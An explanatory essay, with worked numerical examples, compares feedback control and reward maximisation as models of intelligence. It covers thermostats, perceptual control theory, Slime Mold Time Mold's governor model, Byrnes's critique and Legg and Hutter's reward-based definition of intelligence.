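# Intelligence as feedback control or as reward maximisation, and whether an agent can have preferences without optimising

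## What are feedback controllers, reward maximisers and preferences?

Feedback control and reward maximisation are two ways of describing how a system pursues a goal. A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target value and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a house. A reward maximiser receives a number after each action and chooses its actions to make the sum of those numbers over time as large as possible. Engineers use feedback control to run refineries and paper mills, while reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, is based on reward maximisation.

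Feedback control and reward maximisation are also rival models of the mind. The bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold (2025) argue in *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series on psychology, that humans and all other living intelligences are "cybernetic minimizers, not reward maximizers" ("cybernetic" is an older word for feedback control). On their account, an animal tracks many errors at once, such as hunger and cold, and tries to bring each one to zero. Steven Byrnes replies in *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback* that maximising X is the same as minimising −X, so calling an agent a minimiser rather than a maximiser is not enough to tell the two models apart.

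### A room with a thermostat

Let the air outside be at 10 degrees and call the temperature of the room T. Time runs in steps of a few minutes. In each step the room closes a tenth of the gap between itself and the outdoors, and the heating adds u degrees (a negative u means cooling):

T_next = T + 0.1(10 − T) + u

With no heating, the room drifts to 10 degrees and stays there. The householder would like 20, so 20 is the setpoint, the value the controller is meant to hold. The error is the setpoint minus the measured temperature, 20 − T, as in the engineering textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020). Slime Mold Time Mold subtract the setpoint from the measured temperature, which reverses the sign, so in their example a house at 68 °F with a setpoint of 72 °F has an error of −4.

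The simplest controller heats in proportion to the error, u = 0.4(20 − T). The gain, 0.4, sets how much heat the controller adds per degree of error. Starting from 10 degrees, the error is 10, so the heater adds 4 and the room reaches 14. In the next step the heater adds 2.4 while 0.4 leaks away, which brings the room to 16. The room approaches 18, two degrees short of the setpoint, and the remaining distance to 18 halves every step. At 18 the heater supplies 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 degrees per step and the walls lose 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the temperature stops changing. If the room did reach 20, the error would be zero, the heater would shut off and the room would cool again. A proportional controller therefore needs some error to produce any output, at least where there is always a leak to offset.

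A system can therefore settle at a value other than its setpoint. Someone who watched this room without looking inside the thermostat would guess that its target was 18. The unheated room returns to 10 after every disturbance, even though it has no target.

A disturbance is an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint. The University of Illinois lecture course *ECE 486 Control Systems* lists doors opening and closing, changes in the weather, and the number of people in the house as the usual disturbances for a thermostat. Suppose a cold front lowers the outdoor temperature from 10 degrees to 0. An unheated room would end up 10 degrees colder, but the room with the proportional controller cools only from 18 to 16. Feedback has prevented four fifths of the drop without an outdoor thermometer.

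To remove the last two degrees of error, the controller can also use integral control, which keeps a running total of past errors and adds 0.1 times that total to the heating. While the room is below 20 degrees, the total and the heating it adds keep growing. When the room holds steady at 20, the error is zero and the proportional term contributes nothing, but a stored total of 10 supplies exactly the one degree per step that leaks away. Åström and Murray give a short proof that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. If the heating and the error both settle at fixed values, the error must be zero, because any other error would keep changing the total and the heating would never settle. The proof assumes that a resting point exists, but nobody needs to know how leaky the walls are. After the cold front, the same controller brings the room back to 20 degrees as its total climbs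 to 20.

Raising the gain seems an easier remedy, but it works only up to a point. In this room the lasting error under proportional control is 1 divided by (0.1 + gain), which gives two degrees at a gain of 0.4 and one degree at 0.9. But each step multiplies any deviation from the resting point by 0.9 minus the gain, and at a gain of 2.0 that factor is −1.1. A room one degree above its resting point is 1.1 degrees below it a step later, then 1.21 above. The swings grow without limit, or in a real house until the heater and the cooler reach their maximum output. The loop is unstable even though the correction opposes the error at every step, which is what engineers mean by negative feedback.

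| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, gain 0.4 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 17.5 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| The same, with 0.1 × past errors | 10 | 14 | 17 | 19.1 | 20.5 | 21.2 | 21.6 |
| Proportional, gain 2.0 | 10 | 30 | 8 | 32.2 | 5.6 | 34.9 | 2.7 |

The second row has a drawback too, since the room overshoots to 21.6 before it sinks back to 20. Åström and Murray find the same pattern in a simulated process with three identical lags in series. Proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave lasting errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent of the requested change, with more oscillation each time, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. Integral action removes the error there as well, but large integral gains bring the oscillation back. Slime Mold Time Mold, who favour controllers as a design for artificial minds, count wild oscillation among the ways control systems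 fail.

These controllers are widely used in industry. A 2002 survey that Åström and Murray quote covered more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, and 97 per cent of the regulatory ones used the proportional and integral terms above. An optional third term extends the current trend of the error in a straight line, but engineers usually leave it out. A controller with only the first two terms calculates how much heat to supply from the error and its running total. It does not predict the future or compare alternatives.

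### The same room for a reward maximiser

Reinforcement learning has different components. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) divide the world into an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's present situation is. In one of their examples, "cold" comes with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1, "hot" with 0.3 and "roasting" with 0.

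Most of the field adds the notion of a state, a description of the situation that contains whatever matters for what happens next. A policy is then a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes states as x and actions as u, the control engineer's letters, and gives the agent's objective as the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. That sum is the return:

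return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 delayed by five steps is worth 5.9 now. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) notes that because later rewards still count, a high reward far in the future can be worth more than mediocre immediate ones.

The choice of γ, which sets how much future rewards count, can decide which of two agents is better. Legg and Hutter imagine a game that pays 1 whenever the agent plays 1 and nothing when it plays 0. One agent always plays at random. The other plays 0 for a hundred rounds, then 1 until round 5,000, and at random after that. The random agent earns more over the first hundred rounds, the other earns more over the next few thousand, and in the very long run they earn the same per round.

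Such an agent could control the heating. The state is the room's temperature, the action is u, and the reward after each step is −(T − 20)², where T is the temperature after that step. At 20 degrees the reward is 0, at 18 it is −4, and at 14 it is −36. The reward cannot exceed 0, so the best any policy can do is get 0 at every step. Slime Mold Time Mold write that a reward maximiser will always try to drive reward to infinity, but that is impossible here.

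If the heater is strong enough and heating carries no penalty, the best policy picks the u that makes the next temperature exactly 20, which is u = 0.9(20 − T) + 1. From 10 degrees, it adds 10, and the room reaches 20 in one step because it loses nothing to the outdoors during that step. After that, the policy adds 1 degree per step to replace the heat that leaks out. Once the proportional controller rests at 18, it gets a reward of −4 in every step, a return of −40 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0 for the maximiser.

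In engineering terms, that best policy is a proportional controller with a gain of 0.9 plus a constant supply of heat, which hints that a maximiser and a controller may be the same machine described in two ways. The two designs reach the formula differently, however. The engineer chose a form of controller and tuned its gain. A reinforcement learner starts without the setpoint or the leak, tries actions, and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward.

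When the cold front brings the outdoor temperature down to 0 degrees, the policy that was perfect at 10 holds the room at 19, because the constant 1 in its formula stood for a leak that has since doubled. The agent has to learn again, unless its state included the outdoor temperature from the start, in which case the best policy adjusts by itself. The integral controller needs neither, because its running total of past errors makes up for not measuring the outdoor temperature. Much therefore depends on what information each design stores, which the words "controller" and "maximiser" don't specify. The example doesn't prove that controllers are better, since a designer could give the learner a memory of past errors as part of its state.

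In both cases the householder supplies the number 20, as a setpoint in one and as part of the reward formula in the other. Legg and Hutter write that a universe has no built-in reward for particular agents, and that the most accurate model would include a separate goal system that reads the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience, they treat that system as part of the environment. They also remark that their framework, with the parts renamed, describes the controller and plant of control theory, where the plant is the thing being controlled (here, the room).

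### Preferences and utility functions

So far the goals have been numbers. A preference is only a comparison between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". A preference relation contains all of an agent's comparisons over some set of options, including those where the agent is indifferent, meaning it finds the two equally good.

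The householder has three options for the evening. "Warm" is 20 degrees with the window shut, "cool" is 18 degrees with the window shut, and "airy" is 16 degrees with the window open. Suppose she prefers warm to cool and cool to airy.

Her preferences are transitive if she then also prefers warm to airy. They are complete if, for every pair, she either prefers one option or is indifferent. When both conditions hold, a utility function can represent her preferences by giving higher numbers to the options she prefers: 3 for warm, 2 for cool, 1 for airy. The numbers 500, 7 and −2 would work equally well, because only their order matters. For a short list like this one, we can easily build the function by counting how many options on the list, including itself, each option is at least as good as.

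Completeness is the condition that people most readily fail. The householder may prefer a warm house to a cool one and have no view on how an airy one compares with either. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent between cool and airy, transitivity would commit her to preferring warm to airy. Having no view doesn't commit her to that. One can still assign numbers that respect the preferences she does have, say 3 for warm, 1 for cool and 2 for airy, but the 2 is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that disappear once the person learns more or thinks harder from gaps that remain because the options differ in ways she cannot put on one scale, as with the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

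The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to get C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A. She now has the same stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. According to the encyclopedia, the argument assumes that her preferences over stamps combine with money, and that some payment remains worth making for every swap, however much she has already spent. A collector who grows suspicious and stops after the first round keeps the rest of her money, but her preferences may still be cyclic.

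People have also long disagreed about what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, rather than by mental evaluations. Economists have mostly not adopted his definition. Under it, a thermostat arguably prefers 20 degrees to 18, since it acts to raise the temperature from 18 to 20, but if a preference has to be a mental evaluation, a thermostat has none.

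### The two questions

Control and reward maximisation may be two notations for the same thing. In the heated room, the best policy for a reward maximiser turned out to be a feedback rule, and Byrnes's point about signs suggests that translating between the two is easy. The choice between them would matter if they predicted different behaviour, for instance in conditions new to the system, or if evidence from brains favoured one mechanism over the other.

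The other question is whether an agent can keep its preferences and give up optimisation. A reward maximiser ranks all its policies by expected return, and this ranking is complete and transitive because numbers can always be compared. The thermostat does not rank anything. Some researchers would like to build an agent between these two, which prefers some outcomes to others but does not pursue the best one available, as a householder might be content with any temperature from 19 to 21 degrees. Critics answer that an agent which acts on preferences is already optimising. "Optimisation" has several senses in this argument, and the two sides do not always use the same one.

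## Why do some researchers model intelligence as feedback control?

Feedback explains how behaviour can have a purpose without a future event causing it. Someone reaching for a glass seems to move because of a grasp that has not happened yet. In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that negative feedback guides such movements, with the arm moving to reduce the current distance between hand and glass. In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could find a working feedback loop by itself. It switched its own settings at random whenever one of its variables left a permitted range, and stopped once the variable came back.

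Around the same time, the psychologist Kenneth Craik described the human operator of a machine as a servomechanism, a device that follows a command from outside. On that view, a driver's setpoint comes from the bend in the road. William Powers, a control engineer who took up psychology, placed the setpoint inside the driver. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, an article on evaluating psychological therapies, treats this as his crucial addition to cybernetics, along with his claim that the same kind of loop produces all behaviour, from regulating body temperature to maintaining a career. Powers and two colleagues published the idea in 1960, and he expanded it in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). His followers call it perceptual control theory.

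### How Powers's model works

Powers's central claim is that organisms control what they perceive and vary their actions as circumstances require. In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of Powers's book, Scott Alexander illustrates this with driving. Suppose a driver wants to stay 30 metres behind the car ahead, but sees a gap of 34. The error is −4, so she presses the accelerator harder, then eases off as the gap shrinks and the error nears zero. When the road begins to climb, the gap widens a little and she presses harder again. The gap hardly changes, while the pedal moves all the time to compensate for hills and headwinds that she need not perceive.

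The 30-metre setpoint for the gap comes from a higher loop, which might control the perceived risk of an accident. On an icy road the risk rises above its own setpoint, so the risk loop raises the gap setpoint to, say, 60 metres. The gap loop in turn sets the target speed for a loop below it, and so on down to the loops that control the tension of single muscles, which are the only ones that move anything. Each level forms its perceptions by combining signals from the level below. Powers proposed nine levels. The lowest cover muscle tension, position and sequences such as walking, and the highest cover what he called programs, principles and systems.

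This hierarchy explains why the reflexes that hold a limb in place against any push don't also resist voluntary movement. Maximilian Parker and others write in *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020) that a higher loop avoids this conflict by changing the setpoint for the limb's position. The postural loops then move the limb to its new position and hold it there, correcting for disturbances on the way.

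A control loop may have the wrong gain or push in the wrong direction. Powers proposed that when a loop's error stays above a threshold, a separate reorganising system alters the loop's parameters and connections by trial and error until the error falls. This scheme is much like Ashby's homeostat. Reorganisation remains the least tested part of the theory. Parker (2018), in the thesis *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach*, which contains an earlier version of the review, found no tracking study that had explicitly modelled it. The nearest attempt estimated one person's gain for every second of six minutes of continuous practice. The gain rose as the person learned, which fits the theory but would also fit most other accounts of learning.

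Alexander finds Powers convincing about muscles but much less so about the upper levels. He gives the example of Lenin controlling for communism. If someone hides Lenin's pen and paper, Lenin should compensate by doing more of something else communist. If he doesn't, a defender of the theory can always reply that he was really controlling for social status. Because defenders can rename the variable afterwards, no behaviour could count against the theory.

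### Finding the controlled variable

Powers had a remedy for this, at least for quantities that an experimenter can measure and disturb. In his test for the controlled variable, the experimenter guesses which quantity a person is controlling and calculates how far a disturbance would move it if nobody resisted. Then she applies the disturbance. If the quantity moves as far as she calculated, her guess was wrong. If it barely moves because the person's actions cancelled the disturbance, she keeps the guess. The heated room with the proportional thermostat passes this test in part, since a cold front that would have cooled it by ten degrees cooled it by two.

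Most of the evidence comes from tracking tasks on a computer screen. In the basic version, a person uses a handle to hold a cursor on a stationary mark while the computer adds a smooth, unpredictable disturbance to the cursor's position. The person sees only the combined effect of the disturbance and their own movements. In the other common version, the mark moves and the person follows it. Most trials last between 40 seconds and a minute.

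Powers ran the first of these experiments and published them in 1978. According to Parker, such studies find a correlation of about −0.98 between the disturbance and the movements of the handle, but only 0 to 0.1 between the handle and the cursor. The person can see the cursor but not the disturbance, yet her hand movements almost exactly oppose the disturbance and are nearly unrelated to the cursor. If each cursor position triggered a fixed response, as a simple stimulus-response psychology holds, we would expect the opposite.

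In another experiment, Powers put four cursors on the screen. The handle moved all four, and each had its own disturbance, but the participant had to steady only one. To find out which, Powers used a "stability factor", which compares a cursor's actual variation with the variation expected if no one were controlling it. It is near 0 for an uncontrolled cursor and becomes more negative as control improves. The chosen cursor scored between −4 and −9, and the others between −1 and 1. In 1986, the psychologist Richard Marken extended the method by having six people try to keep three cursors at constant distances from one another. The two distances scored about −11.0 and −10.7 on average, whereas the positions of the two cursors that participants could move scored about −1.0 and −1.1. The participants were therefore controlling the distances and letting the positions drift.

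Researchers have found similar patterns away from laboratory screens. A rat guarding a food pellet dodges in complicated ways when another rat tries to steal it, and Heather Bell and Sergio Pellis found that the dodging keeps the distance between the two animals roughly constant. Marken modelled a baseball fielder who keeps two visual quantities constant, the sideways angle of the ball and the speed at which it climbs in his field of view. The simulated fielder reaches the landing point without calculating it, along paths similar to those of real players.

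### What a correlation of 0.99 shows

Supporters of perceptual control theory often cite correlations above 0.99 between their models and human behaviour, which are extremely rare in psychology. The usual model is a single proportional controller with two or three adjustable parameters. It acts on the distance between cursor and target, and its output is smoothed so that it changes gradually. Parker found reported correlations of 0.961 to 0.999 between the model's movements and participants' movements.

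The highest figures come partly from the task. Suppose that two trackers of entirely different design follow the same moving target, and that their misses are unrelated to each other and to the target. If the typical size of a miss is a fraction m of the typical size of the target's own movement, measured by standard deviations, then the correlation between the two trackers is

correlation = 1 / (1 + m²)

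| Typical miss, as a fraction of the target's movement | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two trackers | 0.900 | 0.962 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

Two trackers that miss by a tenth therefore correlate at 0.99 even if they work in completely different ways. Unrelated trackers that miss by between a fifth and a thirtieth would produce about the range that Parker reports. Similar arithmetic applies to the handle and the invisible disturbance. Holding the cursor steady requires the hand to cancel whatever is pushing it, so the correlation is −0.98 even if the cursor wobbles by a fifth as much as the disturbance would have moved it. Parker likewise notes that a close fit "might simply reflect the participant's good tracking performance".

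One famous result is even weaker. In 1989 Powers asked a participant to move the cursor at will during part of a trial, and a model reproduced the movement with a correlation of 0.998. But he had calculated the changing setpoint from the recorded handle and cursor positions, using the model's own equation, so putting that setpoint back into the model was bound to produce nearly the same movement.

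More telling experiments look for conditions in which the candidate models make different predictions. In one, Marken and Powers reversed the effect of the handle in the middle of a trial, so that moving it left now sent the cursor right. For about half a second, until the participants reversed their movements, their corrections drove the cursor away from the target. A feedback loop with the wrong sign behaves the same way. During these episodes, the control model correlated with the participants' cursor at 0.95, only slightly better than the 0.91 that simply copying the target would score.

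Marken also tested whether people control the distance between cursor and target or the visual angle between them. He moved the two further apart on the screen, which changes the angle but not the distance that participants have to match. Participants tracked worse as the separation grew. A model that controls the angle got worse in the same way, while a model that controls distance did not. This shared decline is evidence for the angle model that good tracking alone could not provide.

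Accurate predictions about individuals are also hard to explain as a by-product of skill. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (2017), Parker, Tyson and colleagues had twenty adults complete three blocks of fifteen one-minute trials, two on one day and the last a week later. They fitted the model's parameters to each person's first block and then simulated the other blocks. A person's own model simulated their movements better than models fitted to other participants did, and the parameters stayed consistent over the week. In two earlier studies, fitted models predicted people's movements very accurately, one year later in one study and five years later in the other, though the only participant in the five-year study was its author.

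Small samples like this are common in the field. The 2020 review covers thirteen studies with 53 participants in all, and in five of the studies the only participant was an author. At most four studies checked their models against trials not used to fit them. Three compared the feedback model with an "open-loop" model, in which the target's position directly causes the movement, and the open-loop model failed as soon as there was a disturbance. But Parker judges that in two of these comparisons the researchers had specified the open-loop model in too little detail. Nobody had compared the feedback model with the leading theories of movement, which combine feedback with prediction.

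Such a comparison would matter most for predictable targets. People lag behind an irregular target by 180 to 450 milliseconds because nerve signals take time, but they follow a target that swings back and forth regularly with no lag. A single loop that acts on delayed information always lags, so the standard model cannot reproduce this once it includes a realistic delay. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, suggest a small repair. If the visual system perceives a moving target slightly ahead of its actual position, in proportion to its speed, a feedback loop can use that shifted position and needs no elaborate model of the target's future. Yet people can keep following a regular target for a while after it disappears, though their timing errors grow. A loop without input has nothing to correct, unless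 memory supplies the input. Powers proposed such an "imagination mode", but Parker and colleagues found no tests of it in tracking models.

Models from the optimising tradition also fit tracking data. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* reanalyses the movements of three people who followed a blurred spot with a mouse. Its models assume that people choose their movements to keep a combined measure of misses and effort low. The models' estimates of how uncertain each person was about the spot's position come close to the values from a separate test in which the same people judged positions without tracking. This is a stricter check than a correlation between two well-aimed cursors. So although tracking experiments strongly support the presence of feedback in human movement, they do not single out Powers's version of it.

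### One governor for every need

*The Mind in the Wheel*, by Slime Mold Time Mold, extends the idea from movements to motives. They told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it grew out of their book on obesity, which had led them to think about behaviour in terms of thermostats and set points. In their model, each need has its own feedback loop, which they call a governor. Hunger is probably several governors, for things such as salt, fat and calories, and there are others for thirst, pain, fear and status. They use "emotion" to mean a governor's error signal.

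Many governors share one body, so something must decide among them. Slime Mold Time Mold call this part the selector and describe it as a vote. Each governor votes for actions that should reduce its error and against those that should increase it, and has more votes when more is at stake. The action with the most votes wins if its lead is large enough. If "drink coffee" has 151 votes and "run to catch the bus" has 152, the lead is too small and the person does neither. A gate also filters out weak votes, so that very slight hunger doesn't make someone leave the house for a meal.

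They admit that they cannot say exactly how the selector works, and they designed it without regard to neuroscience. They think it is probably in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and were encouraged to find that Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney had proposed a similar function for those structures in 1999. In the lamprey, a simple fish-like animal, the basal ganglia suppress all movements by default and release one when its signal prevails.

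The series leaves open where the votes come from. They could depend on the present error, so a very thirsty person would have many votes for water. But then someone in no pain would have no votes against touching a hot stove. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that votes may instead depend on the predicted change in error. Eating a sandwich would get votes because it would lower hunger, and touching the stove would get votes against it because it would cause pain. This rule explains more, but a governor following it must predict the results of actions, which a thermostat doesn't do.

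In Slime Mold Time Mold's model, happiness results whenever a governor, one of the mind's control systems, corrects its error. No governor controls happiness or steers choices towards it, so people often choose things that do not make them happy. Slime Mold Time Mold argue that happiness cannot be an emotion in their sense, because a governor would then act to reduce it to zero.

Differences between people follow from the settings of their governors. A person with an unusually strong fear governor is timid, and one with a weak fatigue governor stays up until she collapses. Slime Mold Time Mold suspect that people differ mostly in the strength of their governors and less often in the setpoints, since people maintain nearly the same body temperature and blood salt concentration. They consider body weight the main exception.

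Slime Mold Time Mold's boldest claim in the series is that the mind contains no reward and no value. They argue for it with the example of a mouse in a cage whose temperature swings. A red lever warms the cage and a blue lever cools it, and the mouse learns a value for each. When the cage is too hot, the mouse tries red, gets hotter and gives red a value of −1. Blue brings relief and gets +1, so the mouse presses blue until the cage is too cold, and blue's value sinks to 0. The mouse then stays cold, because the lever that would warm it still has a value of −1.

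This mouse fails because it keeps a single value for each lever, whatever the temperature. The reward maximiser in the heated room avoided this problem because its policy took the temperature as an input. Slime Mold Time Mold anticipate this reply and object that the mouse would need thousands of separate values for hot, cold, breezy and noisy cages, with no way to generalise from one to another. That objection holds for a learner that stores its values in a table, but less so for one that uses a formula to calculate them from the temperature.

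Their own solution is for each governor to learn what the levers do. Blue lowers the temperature by a degree, say, and this is equally true in a hot cage and a cold one. The governor that guards against heat can use the fact in favour of pressing blue, and the governor that guards against cold can use it against. For the learning itself, however, they borrow an algorithm from reinforcement learning called Q-learning, which estimates the value Q of taking action A in situation S and corrects the estimate after each attempt:

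new Q(S, A) = Q(S, A) + α [reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − Q(S, A)]

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. In one of their examples, the old estimate is 7, the reward is 8, the best next value is 2, α is 0.2 and γ is 1. The new estimate is 7 + 0.2 × (8 + 2 − 7) = 7.6. Slime Mold Time Mold run a copy of this algorithm inside every governor, using changes in that governor's error instead of reward.

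A governor that learns in this way has a value function, and the fall in its error acts as a reward. It also loses some of the advantage of the lever example, because "blue lowers the error" is true in a hot cage and false in a cold one, so the governor again needs information about the situation. The model gives up only the single reward shared by the whole animal. Even that returns in part when the selector adds up votes from hunger and fear and compares the totals, since comparing 151 with 152 requires a common scale.

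### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that feedback loops and innate drives are real and that researchers should identify them, but he doubts that they amount to a general theory of the brain. His best-documented example is the AgRP/NPY neurons in the hypothalamus, which play a large part in hunger. Ghrelin, a hormone released by an empty stomach, excites them, while peptide YY from a full gut and leptin from fat cells inhibit them. When active, these neurons make hunger feel bad and eating attractive, affect pain tolerance, and reduce the energy the body uses to keep warm. This is clearly feedback, but Byrnes sees no clean setpoint, no single part that compares a measurement with a setpoint, and nothing that corresponds neatly to the proportional and integral terms of an engineer's controller.

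In a note of July 2026 he directs readers to the literature on "settling points", with a 2004 paper by Berridge as his example. A settling point is a level at which opposing influences balance, with no stored target. Take an invented body that burns 30 calories a day for each kilogram it weighs. Its appetite falls as its fat stores grow, so that it eats 3,500 calories minus 20 for each kilogram. Eating and burning balance when

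3,500 − 20W = 30W, which gives W = 70 kilograms

After an illness, this body's weight climbs back to 70. If someone adds a daily snack of 300 calories, it settles at 76, whereas a body that otherwise ate a fixed 2,100 calories a day would go from 70 to 80. The appetite offsets part of the disturbance, yet the number 70 appears nowhere in the mechanism. We can write the same appetite as 2,100 + 20 × (70 − W), a controller with a setpoint of 70, or equally well as 20 × (175 − W), with a setpoint of 175. We cannot tell which setpoint is right by measuring weight and food, because the two formulas are the same equation. We would have to find the part of the body that stores a setpoint before we could say it has one in the strict sense.

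This weakens the comparison of a governor to a small thermostat more than it weakens the model as a whole. Slime Mold Time Mold could accept hunger loops without a comparator and keep the voting in their model, but they could no longer equate hunger with an error signal.

Byrnes's more fundamental objection is to the idea that pleasure is corrected error. The idea fits the relief of emptying a full bladder, but Byrnes also lists sex, a brownie sundae, a puppy's lick, a beautiful view, a joke and heroin, and asks what error each of them corrects. One can always answer "insufficient laughter" or "insufficient heroin", but only by inventing the error after seeing the pleasure, just as one can decide after the fact that Lenin was controlling for status. Byrnes prefers to say that pleasure signals that something good is happening, and that correcting an imbalance in the body is one important case.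 This account is also loose, since it does not say which things count as good, but it does not require a hidden error behind every pleasure.

He adds that anger does not behave like an error signal. A governor should reduce its error to zero, but angry people tend to look for further reasons to be angry, and anxious people dwell on what might go wrong. The two models also disagree about depression, in a way that epidemiologists could examine. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that someone whose needs are always met corrects few large errors, produces little happiness and may become depressed. Byrnes would like to see statistics because, as he understands it, depressive episodes often follow a misfortune such as a bereavement.

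His next example is a person who avoids drinking now so that she won't need the toilet later. Her bladder is empty, so the bladder governor has no error and, Byrnes suggests, should be inactive. He says he may have misunderstood this part, and he partly has, because Slime Mold Time Mold let governors vote against actions predicted to raise their error from zero. The bladder governor could vote against drinking, just as the pain governor votes against touching a hot stove.

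But the water does no harm for an hour or two, and it matters only if, say, she will be on a motorway by then. To vote correctly, the governor needs information about the journey, the distance to the next service station and the time water takes to pass through the body. Either each governor stores this information itself, or they all use a shared store. Byrnes notes that people know a great deal that isn't tied to any particular need, such as how to spell. A shared store is compatible with voting governors, but most of the intelligence would then lie in the store and in whatever uses it to make predictions, and the theory of governors explains little about either.

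Byrnes also sees no need for the gate. In his account, someone who is slightly hungry compares going out for a meal with watching television, and stays at home because the small benefit of eating does not outweigh the effort. Both accounts predict that she stays at home. They might differ when eating takes almost no effort, for instance if the food is within reach. A gate on the hunger signal would still block the action, but if she is comparing plans, even slight hunger could be enough to make her eat. Slime Mold Time Mold have not decided whether the gate acts on governors or on actions, so this experiment would not yet test a settled prediction.

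Experiments on governors are difficult to interpret. Slime Mold Time Mold, for example, propose testing whether people prefer iodised salt, which might reveal a governor for iodine. Byrnes replies that iodised salt may just taste different and remind people of a favourite restaurant. Even if people who lack iodine preferred it more strongly, they might have learned over the years that a certain taste precedes feeling better. Similarly, Powers's test can establish that an animal keeps some quantity steady, but not whether it does so through an innate loop or a learned habit.

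Byrnes would be persuaded by a detailed hypothesis about the mechanism, backed by evidence from the cells themselves. He thinks at least two innate drives meet this standard: hunger, through the AgRP/NPY neurons, and the need for company in rodents. For the second, he cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which he describes as showing a feedback circuit for loneliness. If he is right about the study, it supports one of the more speculative parts of *The Mind in the Wheel*, that a social need can have its own feedback loop, much as hunger does.

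A circuit that registers loneliness could still influence behaviour in more than one way. Slime Mold Time Mold propose that it directly adds weight to actions such as visiting a friend. In the account Byrnes prefers, the brain registers relief from loneliness or cold as good, and a learned value function comes to favour plans that are predicted to bring such relief. On this account, the feedback loops help determine what is rewarding, and the brain chooses actions by comparing their expected rewards.

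## Why do others model intelligence as reward maximisation?

A single number, the reward, can represent almost any goal. Lecture slides from McGill University give the examples of an animal minimising its hunger, a program winning at Go and a kitchen robot keeping things clean. If each receives a reward that rises as it succeeds, all three have the same problem of getting more reward. In Slime Mold Time Mold's model, a governor keeps an animal's hunger low. Researchers who favour reward agree that animals keep their hunger low, but treat this as one way of getting reward.

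In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton generalised this idea into the reward hypothesis. He proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards, meaning the sum averaged over chance outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines this with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, a machine that maximises reward well enough is intelligent.

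### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter compare definitions of intelligence by psychologists and condense them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a formula, they need a way to tell any agent what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit the agent to that goal, and explaining it in words would rule out dogs and cats. They settle on reward, which works as treats do for an animal trainer. The intelligence of an agent π is then

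Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could describe, including random ones. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they need no discount factor. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

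They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 20 bits, and the 20-bit program described chess. A chess specialist that scores 1 at chess and 0.1 in the other two has an intelligence of about 0.016. A generalist that scores 0.6 in both simple environments and 0 at chess has about 0.094, six times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rate Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, very low. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI or calculate the formula exactly, because no program can compute K in general. The scores also depend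 on the programming language used to measure K, which matters most for very simple agents.

The formula doesn't specify how the agent works internally. A thermostat is scored on the reward its behaviour collects, even though it has no access to that reward. Someone who thinks minds are feedback controllers could accept this definition of intelligence and argue that the best-scoring agents we can build will be controllers.

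### Is one reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) goes further, proposing that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. The argument relies on the environment being rich. Suppose an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand how tides move stones, persuade people to help and eventually develop new technology. Perception, language and social skill would all emerge because they help the agent collect more pebbles, with no separate goal for any of them.

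The example makes it plausible that these abilities would increase reward. It doesn't show that a learner that starts with random actions would discover them from a reward as sparse as the occasional pebble. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, add that describing a squirrel as a maximiser of "survival" explains little about how that reward works or how to build one that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

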